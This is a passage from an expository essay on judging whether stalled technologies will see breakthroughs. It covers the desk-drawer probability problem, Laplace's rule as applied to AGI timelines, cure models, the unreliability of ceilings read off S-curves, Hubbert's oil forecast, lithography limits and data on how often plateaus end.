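| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer lowers the long-term hope and raises the short-term hope. The reason is clearest if we treat "somewhere else" as two extra drawers that the searcher can't open, which makes ten equally likely places at the start. After seven empty drawers, three places remain, and the searcher can open only one. In general, with n drawers, a starting probability L and i empty drawers, the long-term hope is (n − i)L/(n − iL) and the short-term hope is L/(n − iL).

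Most people find this hard. Falk and her colleagues gave 61 students versions of the desk problem and an equivalent problem about a late bus. Only 12 got both directions right, and none gave the correct numbers. Many kept one of the two probabilities fixed, as if it were a property of the desk. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Keeping a forecast unchanged after a slowdown because the ceiling is fixed is the same mistake, since the slowdown changes what an observer has reason to believe about the ceiling. When the researchers drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group of 54 solved the problem, but none of the 54 could then solve the bus version.

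No number of empty drawers lowers the long-term hope of someone who starts out certain of success, because a starting probability of 100 per cent never changes under the formula. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, and each empty bust only makes him more hopeful about the next. Similarly, for someone who is certain that a breakthrough will come, no slowdown can be evidence against it.

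Many failures in research do not mean that success must be close, even though the short-term hope rises with each empty drawer. It rises because the searcher knows that there are eight drawers and that each failure leaves fewer. Nobody knows how many approaches to a research problem there are, and researchers usually try the promising ones first. Suppose instead that the desk has an endless row of drawers, with a 40 per cent chance that the letter is in the first, 20 per cent in the second, 10 per cent in the third and so on, which again adds up to 80 per cent.

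| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |

Both hopes now fall together. But research also differs from the desk search in ways that can raise them. A failed approach can teach people where to look next, and an approach that seemed to fail may work later. Gallager's low-density parity-check codes were neglected for decades, until hardware was good enough to use them.

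Watching whether researchers carry on doesn't help us judge the chance of a breakthrough either. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) presents an economic model in which a researcher chooses among many projects, only one of which can lead to success. If the search is worth starting, the best plan is to continue until the innovation is found, and there is a positive chance that it never will be. In this model, sensible people may therefore keep investing in a search that never ends.

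### Waiting as evidence

The desk problem assumes a known starting probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the case in which we know only the results of past trials. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance is equally plausible. After N failures and no successes, his *rule of succession* gives the next trial a 1/(N + 2) chance of success. This is the success rate we would get by adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure.

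*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance by 2036.

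Davidson rejects this calculation because the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success before any trials, which implies an even chance in 1956 of AGI within a year. He replaces the 1/2 with a *first-trial probability* based on comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The starting assumptions are then partly informed, hence the name "semi-informative priors". In his preferred version, a first-trial probability of 1/X becomes 1/(X + N) after N failures. For yearly trials, he favours first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100.

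The last column of the next table shows the same kind of calculation for a sceptic who initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the goal is impossible. The other columns leave out that possibility.

| First-trial probability | Chance per year after 64 failures | Chance within the next 16 years | "Impossible" after 64 failures, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% | 88% |
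| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4% | 12% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1% | 11% |

The same 64 years without success should greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected success almost at once, but barely change that of someone who expected it to take centuries. Davidson similarly concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence for a low chance of building it by 2036. Someone who put that chance well below 5 per cent must have based it mainly on how hard they would have expected the problem to be before anyone had tried it.

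Davidson's own central estimate for 2036 was about 8 per cent, and plausible inputs gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent. AI has changed so much since he published it in March 2021 that the method is now of more interest than the figure. The method deliberately leaves out the pace of progress. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the resources spent and whether AGI existed yet. A slowdown is further evidence that has to be assessed separately, as in the three-hypothesis example.

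### Why "never" and "late" are hard to tell apart

Medical statisticians have a well-developed version of this problem. After treatment for cancer some patients relapse and others never do, and a doctor would like to know the size of the second group. But a patient who has not relapsed by the end of a study may be cured or may just relapse later. *Cure models* describe the mixture with a simple formula:

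S(t) = c + (1 − c) × U(t)

S(t) is the share of all patients who have not relapsed by time t, c is the cured share, and U(t) is the share of *uncured* patients who have not relapsed by time t. As time passes, U(t) shrinks to zero and S(t) flattens at c. For technologies, a cured patient corresponds to a breakthrough that never comes, and a late relapse corresponds to a breakthrough that comes after a long wait.

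But the curve can also look flat before it has reached c. In the early 1990s Maller and Zhou worked out the condition for avoiding this, called *sufficient follow-up*: the study must be able to last as long as the latest time at which an uncured patient could still relapse. If the study is too short, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, nothing in the data can separate cured patients from those who will relapse later. Judging by eye whether follow-up is sufficient is also risky. Yuen and Musta (2024) warn in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* that a long plateau can be misleading and lead doctors to overestimate the cured share.

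Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analyse a trial of 261 leukaemia patients, in which the event was relapse, death or failure of the initial treatment. The last event came after 4.6 years, and the longest follow-up was 7.3 years. One test of whether follow-up was sufficient compares the event-free period at the end with the period of equal length just before it. The final 980 days of follow-up had no events, and the 980 days before the last event had 19, when about 10 would have been enough to pass the test. The estimated share of long-term survivors was 32 per cent. When the researchers cut the same data off after one year, the survival curve was still falling and showed no plateau.

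In *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,743 patients diagnosed with prostate cancer between 2016 and 2022. When follow-up ended after 6.9 years, an estimated 82.6 per cent had not died of the disease, but the fitted model put the cured share at only 76.9 per cent, implying that more would die of it later. The model estimated that the survival curve would take another 1.9 years to come within 5 percentage points of its final level, and another 13.3 years to come within half a point. The model's estimates depend on an assumed mathematical shape for late deaths that nobody has observed yet.

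Ending follow-up early often makes the share of patients cured look too large, which for technologies would mean too much confidence that a breakthrough will never come. The error can also go the other way. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a comparison of earlier and later results from six cancer trials, in which the early estimates of average survival were sometimes well off, in a direction nobody could have predicted.

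A technology forecaster has much less evidence than these statisticians, who have data on hundreds or thousands of patients with the same disease, many of whom have already relapsed and so show how long relapses take. The forecaster has one technology and perhaps a few dozen loosely similar ones. Doctors also have some idea of how late a relapse can come, but no one can name a latest possible date for a successor to a stalled method.

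Much then depends on how soon one would have expected the successor. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to "never" and "late", where "late" means a 5 per cent chance of success each year. After 36 years without success, the chance of "never" rises to 86 per cent. If "late" means 1 per cent a year, it rises to only 59 per cent. The exponent of matrix multiplication had been almost flat for about 36 years when it dropped sharply in October 2026. A forecaster who started in 1990 with the 5 per cent assumption would by then have thought such a drop very unlikely, while one who started with 1 per cent would still have considered it a serious possibility. They could not have determined which assumption was right from the flat record alone.

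## Estimating a ceiling from a curve that bends

Forecasters who want to estimate the ceiling often fit an S-curve to past data and read off the level at which it flattens. If that level is below what the breakthrough requires, the breakthrough looks impossible. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) notes that such curves often fit past data very well, but argues that they forecast badly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

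### Why early data leave the ceiling open

Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential

K × exp(r(t − t₀))

Early data can determine the growth rate r, but they cannot separate the ceiling K from the midpoint t₀. Doubling the ceiling makes almost no visible difference to the early curve if the midpoint also moves later by 0.69/r years. The three curves below all have r = 1 per year.

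| Year | Ceiling 100, midpoint at year 0 | Ceiling 200, midpoint at year 0.7 | Ceiling 1,000, midpoint at year 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −4 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.83 |
| −3 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 67 | 91 |
| 3 | 95 | 182 | 668 |

Up to year −3 the curves stay within 5 per cent of each other, although their ceilings differ by a factor of ten. Someone whose measurements are only accurate to within 5 per cent could not tell them apart.

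Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would settle its value. The ceiling of a logistic curve is identifiable, since three exact values determine the whole curve, but small errors in those values make the calculated ceiling unreliable. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) tested this on simulated logistic data and found that measurements from the early and middle years left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

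For some other S-curves, even perfect early data can't be used to estimate the ceiling. Sandberg and his colleagues describe a process that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then begins to slow, so even infinitely many exact measurements below the halfway level would carry no information about the ceiling. Something similar can happen when a new product spreads. The early buyers are enthusiasts, and if the rest of the public behaves differently, early sales can't be used to predict where sales will level off.

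Sandberg and colleagues also found that logistic curves fitted before the inflection point tend to mistakenly put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the midpoint close to the present date. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint moved forward with the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived. A forecaster who refits the curve every year may therefore conclude every year that the technology is about halfway to its limit.

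### The choice of formula

Data from around the bend are more informative, but the ceiling they imply depends on the formula. A logistic bends at half its ceiling. The *Gompertz curve*, K × exp(−exp(−r(t − t₀))), flattens more gradually and bends at K/e, about 37 per cent of its ceiling. If a technology stands at 50 points when its yearly gains begin to shrink, its ceiling is 100 under the logistic and 136 under the Gompertz. *A closer look at parameter identifiability, model selection and handling of censored data* (2023), on models of tumour growth, uses a family of curves that runs from the Gompertz through the logistic to exponential growth that stops abruptly at the ceiling. Under that last curve, the technology would already be at its ceiling of 50. A power law, in which quality is proportional to, say, the square root of a technology's age, keeps slowing down but has no ceiling.

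The next table takes three consecutive yearly values from the logistic with a ceiling of 100 and fits three formulas to them. Each formula has three adjustable numbers, so each passes exactly through all three points. (The power law is in the time since a starting date, which the fit also chooses.)

| Three yearly values | Formula | Forecast for next year | Forecast five years ahead | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
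| 11.92, 26.89, 50.00 | Logistic | 73 | 99 | 100 |
| | Gompertz | 80 | 219 | 365 |
| | Power law | 83 | 330 | none |
| 50.00, 73.11, 88.08 | Logistic | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| | Gompertz | 97 | 105 | 105 |
| | Power law | 100 | 133 | none |

With data up to the bend, the three formulas give fairly close forecasts for next year, but the logistic has a ceiling of 100, the Gompertz has one of 365, and the power law has none. Rounding the three measurements to whole numbers would be enough to move the Gompertz ceiling from 365 to 351. With data from after the bend, the logistic and the Gompertz nearly agree, but the power law, which has no ceiling, still fits perfectly. More measurements would help to choose between the formulas if the noise is smaller than the few per cent that separate them. A forecaster who needs only the next year or two can let the trend fade without estimating a ceiling.

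Real outbreaks show the same effect. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, Zhao, Musa and colleagues (2019) fitted three formulas to reported Zika cases in eight parts of Brazil. For Rio Grande, the logistic gave a final total of 634 cases, the Gompertz 772, and a more flexible version of the logistic 595. All three explained more than 99.5 per cent of the variation in the data, which covered the whole reporting period. In Bahia, which had about a hundred times as many cases, the three totals were within 8 per cent of each other.

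Zhao and his colleagues are fairly optimistic, having found that forecasts of the final total became reasonably accurate shortly after the turning point. But a forecaster also has to know that the turning point has passed, and that it is the last one. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* looked back at the 2003 outbreak of the lung disease SARS in Toronto, where infections levelled off and then rose again in a second phase. Each of the outbreak's three turning points could be detected only 5 to 10 days after it happened. No comparable figure exists for technologies, whose records may change only once in several years.

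### The size and direction of the error

The best-known attempt to measure the error in a fitted ceiling is Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data and tabulated the errors. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, the error on the ceiling will be less than 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis gives the figures as 40,000 fits and 95 per cent confidence, but the abstract of the original study is the better authority. One in ten such fits can therefore be expected to miss the ceiling by more than 20 per cent.

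An error of 20 per cent is tolerable for many purposes, but the rule has two conditions that a technology forecaster can seldom check. First, the real process must follow a logistic curve, because the rule is based on data simulated from logistic curves. Second, the data must cover half the curve, which nobody can know without knowing the ceiling. Fitting a curve doesn't solve this problem, because early fits tend to put the ceiling at twice the current level wherever it really is, which makes the data appear to cover half the curve.

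Modis, who by his own estimate had fitted logistic curves two or three times a day for 22 years, also warns that the fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Whatever the program, he writes, the curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noise in the data makes this worse. To compensate, he fits the same data several times, weighting the years differently each time, and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable.

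Even so, his forecast of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low after ten years, and Golden and Zantek (2004) criticised it as inaccurate. According to *Statistical Framework* (2024), a later paper on Nobel statistics, the curve fitted the awards from 1901 to 1987 very well but implied about 235 American prizes by the end of 2002, when the actual number was 270. That is a shortfall of 13 per cent, so the two figures probably reflect different ways of counting the prizes.

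Modis replied that he had been unlucky, since 18 per cent was within the expected error. That is a fair reply, but he had already corrected for the bias towards low ceilings and still came out low. The more basic problem is that a ceiling on the total number of American laureates means that Americans eventually stop winning, and it is hard to see what would cause that while the committees go on awarding prizes. The excellent fit to 87 years of data did not reveal this problem. *Statistical Framework* describes a later model in which Americans win about half of all future prizes, so the total has no ceiling.

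For arguments about slowdowns, the direction of the bias matters more than its size. A forecaster who fits S-curves to slowing technologies will too often estimate a ceiling just above the present level and so conclude that a breakthrough is out of reach.

### Spain's epidemic in spring 2020

Formulas such as the logistic assume that growth will stop. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied a case in which nobody knew whether it would. Their model of COVID-19 in Spain divides people into those who can catch the disease, those in confinement, those infected, and those who have recovered or died. People enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, for example because they have essential jobs or break the rules.

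In this model a lockdown always bends the curve, but it can lead to two outcomes. Let R₀ be the number of people whom each patient infects at the start. If R₀ × p/(p + q) is less than 1, infections peak and then decline. If it is greater than 1, growth slows for some weeks and then settles into a slower exponential, which continues until too few people are left to infect. The central estimates for Spain at the end of March imply the second outcome, with infections doubling every 1.7 days at first and eventually about every 31 days.

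Fitted to the data up to 29 March, two weeks into Spain's national lockdown, the model gave forecasts of which only 26 per cent had lockdown producing a peak, and those put it on widely differing dates. The data so far did little to settle whether or when the curve would peak. The actual peak came around 18 April. This doesn't show that the 26 per cent was wrong, because unlikely things happen and because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which changed the process after the forecast.

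After the peak, it was clear that growth had stopped, but it was still uncertain when the epidemic would end. Using data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, Castro and colleagues estimated when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000. The possible dates covered about three months, centred on the end of October.

Better data would not have solved the problem. The researchers generated an artificial epidemic with no noise or gaps, using parameter values for which the lockdown fails, and gave the model only the growing phase. The model still gave a 3 per cent chance that the lockdown would succeed. They point out that logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent growth that slows without stopping, so fitting one to Spain's March data would have produced a ceiling whether or not the epidemic was heading for one.

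### Oil production in the United States

The most famous forecast of this kind is that of M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, did not read the ceiling off the curve. He started from the fact that yearly oil output begins at zero, must eventually return to zero, and in between cannot add up to more than the oil in the ground. Geologists' estimates led him to a total of 150 billion barrels for the United States, of which 52.5 billion were already gone. He found that he could hardly draw a curve with that total unless output peaked at about 1965. In case the estimate was too low he also drew a curve for 200 billion barrels, which moved the peak only to about 1970. (The peak in yearly output is the inflection point of the total extracted so far.)

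Output did peak in 1970, and then it fell for most of the next four decades.

| Year | US crude oil output (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 9.6 |
| 2008 | 5.0 |
| 2018 | 10.96 |
| 2025 | 13.6 |

The figures for 1970 and 2008 come from *About U.S. Oil Production*, which Meyer (2024) wrote for the industry's trade association. The later two come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018, surpassing the previous record* (2019) and *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026). The EIA attributes the recovery mainly to horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which release oil from shale and other dense rocks. By November 2017 these rocks yielded 5.09 million barrels a day, about as much as the whole country had produced in 2008. Output in 2025 was about 42 per cent above the 1970 peak.

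Both sides of the argument about slowdowns can cite this case. Hubbert correctly forecast the date of the peak 14 years ahead. He was less accurate about its height. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* compares his forecast of 3 billion barrels a year with an actual 3.5 billion. The date also depended on his estimate of the total recoverable oil, and the estimate he preferred put the peak in 1965. He got the correct date by adding 50 billion barrels, an arbitrary addition according to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest*. Other experts thought the total was far larger. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists estimates from 1961 and 1962 that range from about 400 billion barrels to, by inference, 1,000 billion. A forecaster who trusted those estimates would have expected a much later peak.

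Hubbert's total covered the oil that the industry could extract with the methods of his time. He judged that for the next 10 or 15 years better methods would hardly affect the date of the peak, though they might slow the decline afterwards. His judgment held for 1970 but not for 2018. His own paper describes a precedent in Illinois, where output rose after 1905, when prospectors relied on rocks visible at the surface, and then fell for about 25 years. In 1937 the industry began searching there again with seismographs, and by 1940 output had reached a second peak considerably higher than the first.

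In 2008, almost forty years of mostly falling production would have supported a bell-shaped curve fitted to national oil output. Forecasts of a peak in world production have done worse. Sandberg and his colleagues report that such forecasts had appeared steadily since 1956 and had fairly consistently failed, even though the field has plenty of data and the resource is certainly finite.

### When S-curves work

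Defenders of S-curves can answer that most of these failures come from using the curve where it doesn't apply. Modis would use it only for things that multiply and compete for a limited resource, like rabbits on an island. If forecasters can name that resource and measure it separately, they don't have to guess the ceiling from the bend. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and no more than 100 per cent of households can own a refrigerator. Physicists calculated the maximum efficiency of silicon solar cells, 29.4 per cent, without reference to past progress. Hubbert's forecast did as well as it did because he based his total on geology.

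This reply is largely right, and critics of curve fitting accept much of it. Sandberg and his colleagues recommend using outside knowledge wherever possible. They cite a rule that logistic forecasts become reliable once the curve has passed a third of its ceiling, but would trust it only when independent evidence fixes the ceiling. To test how much it helps to know the growth rate in advance, they ran 500 trials, each estimating a curve's ceiling from five noisy points before its midpoint. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 with the growth rate unknown and 1.04 with it known. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

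Modis also accepts a weaker justification for inferring logistic growth, that the data fit a large section of an S-curve well. The power law that passes exactly through 50, 73 and 88 is a reason to doubt that a good fit alone is enough, and so are the Nobel prizes.

His other condition is harder to apply to breakthroughs. A logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", by which he means the kinds of events that occurred during the period of the data. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he replied that competitors had done so many times before, so the curve already allowed for it. The oil industry had also adopted new techniques many times before 1970. By this reasoning, the forecast decline should have allowed for shale drilling, but it didn't. If shale drilling was too new in kind to count, the forecast excluded the sort of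 event that people who ask about breakthroughs most want to know about.

Anyone who fits an S-curve to a technology therefore has to name what is running out and measure how much of it there is without using the performance record. For a jet aircraft, it might be the heat that the airframe can withstand. They then have to convert that amount into a performance ceiling that they can compare with the threshold. They also have to state which methods the ceiling depends on, as Hubbert did. The 100 per cent limit on a test score doesn't qualify, because it is a limit of the test rather than the technology. The same requirements apply to sigmoids fitted to AI time horizons, the lengths of task that AI models can complete. If nobody can name and measure the limiting resource, the honest course is to fit several formulas, including one without a ceiling, and report how much the answers differ.

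## The limit of a method and the limit of a goal

Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to particular methods. Silicon solar cells, for example, have an efficiency cap of 29.4 per cent, but cells that add a layer of a second material have passed 30 per cent because the extra layer uses light that silicon wastes. The cap is therefore the limit of one method of producing solar power efficiently, and it limits the goal only for someone who specifically wants a better silicon cell.

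The limit of a goal is the highest level that any method can reach, including methods nobody has thought of yet. It can't be lower than the limit of the method in use, and it may be much higher. A slowdown is mainly evidence about the method setting the records at the time. Ruling out a breakthrough requires an argument that covers every possible method, as Shannon's theorem does for codes on a given channel. Such arguments are rare. Good evidence that the present method will fall short is much more common.

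### Foster's S-curves

Richard Foster, a management consultant, built a theory of technological change on this distinction in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve towards a natural limit, and that a rival with a higher limit then takes over and follows its own S-curve. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites Foster's example of sailing ships. However much builders refine the design, the ships' speed is limited by how efficiently sails turn wind into motion.

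The strongest form of the theory avoids the problems of curve fitting because it derives the limit from physics before progress has slowed. The historian Edward Constant described aerospace engineers who foresaw the limits of the piston engine in this way. Devendra Sahal, who studied long records of technical performance, explained why a design can also stop improving before it reaches a physical limit. Engineers improve an established design by making it bigger, smaller or more complicated, and at some point it becomes unworkable.

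If Foster is right, a slowdown is a sign that it is time to look for a new method, not a reason to give up on the goal. But this relies on two claims that we can test against history: that experts can tell where a method's limit lies, and that people find a new method when the old one reaches its limit.

### Optical lithography

Rebecca Henderson tested the first claim on optical aligners, the machines that print circuits onto silicon chips. An aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the *resist*. Smaller features make faster chips. The machines of the late 1960s printed features of 10 to 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and by 1994 production machines printed features well below 1 micron.

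The limit looked easy to calculate. The smallest image that an aligner can focus is

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the resist and other process details. In 1977, when confident predictions of a limit began, experts took k to be about 1 and the largest practical aperture to be about 0.167. They also doubted that aligners could use wavelengths much below 0.24 microns. Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of about 1.44 microns. Aligners using X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, were expected to replace optical aligners before the end of the 1980s.

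The figure of 0.167 depended on how precisely factories could work at the time as well as on optics. A larger lens gives a sharper image but a smaller *depth of focus*, the distance over which the image stays sharp, which is about 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chipmakers wanted this distance to be three times the smallest feature, to leave room for error. If the depth of focus is set to three times the smallest feature, with k at 1, the wavelength cancels out and the aperture is 0.5/3, or 0.167.

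The next table applies the formula to Henderson's figures, with the wavelength fixed at 0.24 microns.

| Assumptions | Numerical aperture | k | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses, with less depth of focus | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and process control, in production | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| The same, in research settings | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

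All the inputs except the wavelength had changed. The aligners of the 1970s used reflective lenses, which are hard to build with apertures above 0.167, but chipmakers began using refractive lenses in 1978. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made refractive lenses much larger than experts had thought possible. Chipmakers also learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the smallest feature instead of three times as large. By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns, a seventh of the original figure, and expected optical lithography to be replaced within three or four years. It again lasted longer than expected, and chipmakers later used it for features well under 0.1 microns.

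Henderson attributes the mistaken limit to years of refining one design, which had led experts to treat the lenses, resists and factories of the day as fixed. She adds that if X-ray machines had taken over on schedule, historians could have cited the formula as proof that optical lithography had reached a physical limit. The mistake would then have looked like a correct prediction, because nobody would have tested the limit.

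Lithography is a single case, chosen because it was surprising, so it can't show that predicted limits are usually wrong. The predicted limit for silicon solar cells, for example, has held. A predicted limit deserves more trust when fewer of the inputs to its calculation can improve. The silicon limit was calculated from the properties of silicon and sunlight, which engineers can't change, whereas the lithography limit was calculated from lenses, resists and working habits, which they can.

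Firms can also see different limits in the same technology, as Clayton Christensen found in his 1992 study of disk-drive components. According to Henderson, he suggested that such predictions could be self-fulfilling, because a firm that believed a component was near its limit would put its resources into a competing one. Its slow progress with the old component would then seem to confirm the belief. Competition can also speed up progress in an old technology. Home iceboxes improved dramatically once they had to compete with electric refrigerators, and gas lighting improved so much that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. Both had improved slowly before then partly because they lacked competition.

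### Steps and waits

Foster's theory also predicts that each technology improves along a smooth S-curve and that its successor overtakes it only once. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then rose in sharp steps. Rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once. Liquid-crystal monitors first passed cathode-ray monitors in resolution in 1996, but cathode-ray monitors retook the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001.

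*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turns this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. The model separately forecasts how long a technology's performance will stay flat and how large its next step will be. Both forecasts combine the technology's own past with the typical behaviour of other technologies, so the model can forecast even technologies with little history.

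The researchers collected the best performance of any commercial product for each of 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. They hid the last five years of each record and compared several models' forecasts with what happened. The last column of the table shows how the models did when given extra information, such as when the technology was introduced and how many rivals it had.

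| Model | Forecast shape | Median error | Median error with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Flat periods and steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | Ever faster growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 means that a forecast is off by about 22 per cent and 0.45 by about 57 per cent. Assuming no change for five years was more accurate than either S-curve. This result is useful for planning the next product, but it is weak evidence about an eventual breakthrough, because a technology that improves once in ten years will show no improvement in many five-year periods.

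The success of Step And Wait doesn't show that plateaus end, either. The model always forecasts another step eventually, so it cannot represent a technology that has stopped improving permanently. It also missed some large changes. Its forecast for light-emitting diodes was off by about a factor of four.

A long wait gives little reason to expect that a stalled technology will improve by a large step. Across the 25 technologies that Sood and colleagues studied, those with longer waits tended to improve in smaller steps. Incandescent bulbs had the longest average wait, nearly 20 years, and some of the smallest steps. After adjusting for other factors, however, the researchers did find slightly larger steps after longer waits.

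### How often plateaus end

A forecaster facing a plateau would like to know how often past plateaus have ended. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is one of the few attempts to collect the data. It examines 11 series of technological records and finds 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, lasting 21 years on average. The table sorts the plateaus by whether they ended within the data, with the length of each in brackets.

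| Record | Plateaus that ended | Plateaus that ran to about the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor fuel efficiency | – | 1940 (30 years) |
| Locomotive pulling force | – | 1955 (10 years) |
| Steam power plant efficiency | 1933 (5 years), 1943 (5 years) | 1960 (10 years) |
| Crewed altitude | 1935 (16 years) | 1970 (53 years) |
| Land speed | 1909 (12 years), 1939 (24 years) | 1970 (27 years) |
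| Structure height | 1963 (46 years) | – |
| Superconducting temperature | 1988 (27 years) | – |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1935 (5 years), 1960 (20 years) | – |
| Light intensity | 1943 (17 years), 1976 (19 years) | – |
| Optical fibre performance | 1985 (5 years) | – |
| Bridge span | 1937 (45 years) | – |

By this count, 13 of the 18 plateaus ended. The two for particle accelerators were only slowdowns, and excluding them leaves 11 of 16. Those 16 plateaus lasted 351 years in total, so about one ended for every 32 years of plateau. If every plateau had the same chance of ending each year, that chance would be about 3 per cent, and a plateau would have roughly even odds of ending within 22 years.

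Of the seven plateaus that lasted more than 20 years, four ended within the data. So it would have been a mistake to write off a technology merely because its record had been flat for two decades. But Foster's second claim, that a successor arrives when the old method reaches its limit, looks too optimistic if the wait is often that long. It is also unclear how many of these plateaus began because a method had reached its limit. AI Impacts lists other possible causes, including regulation, changes in fuel prices and the Second World War, which drew researchers into other work.

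These figures are rough because AI Impacts picked out the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis. It doesn't count the years from the mid-1970s to 1986, for instance, when the record superconducting temperature stayed at about 23 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero). The average of 21 years is also too low, because it treats unfinished plateaus as if they had ended when the data did. The land-speed plateau that began in 1970 ran to the end of its data in 1997, and the altitude plateau was still unfinished in 2023.

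A plateau also counts as over when a record rises at all, but a breakthrough requires the record to reach a particular threshold, so the frequency of large jumps is relevant. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for such jumps in 38 trends, some of them centuries long. It counted a jump as large if it brought at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate all at once, and as robust if it was clearly out of line with the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years.

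Plateaus therefore ended about thirty times as often as large robust jumps occurred. The two samples differ, and the thousand-year figure depends on trends with long stretches of poor early data, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that most plateaus end with fairly ordinary progress. The rate at which plateaus end is thus more encouraging for someone whose threshold lies just above the current record than for someone who needs a hundredfold improvement.

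Even one jump per thousand years is probably too high for technologies in general. AI Impacts (2019) says its cases are likely to be "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, because it was looking for them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separately found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, and its author guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would be 8 per cent of technologies instead of 32. The individual jumps are less doubtful. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* says that many small errors in the data are to be expected, but that it would be surprising if the list of large robust jumps gained or lost more than three entries.

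### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and for half a century biologists tried to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, teams submit predictions, and assessors compare the predictions with laboratory measurements without knowing which team made which.

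The main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure, work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that a prediction scoring near 20 is largely random, one near 50 has the overall shape right, and one above 95 is as accurate as a model built from laboratory data.

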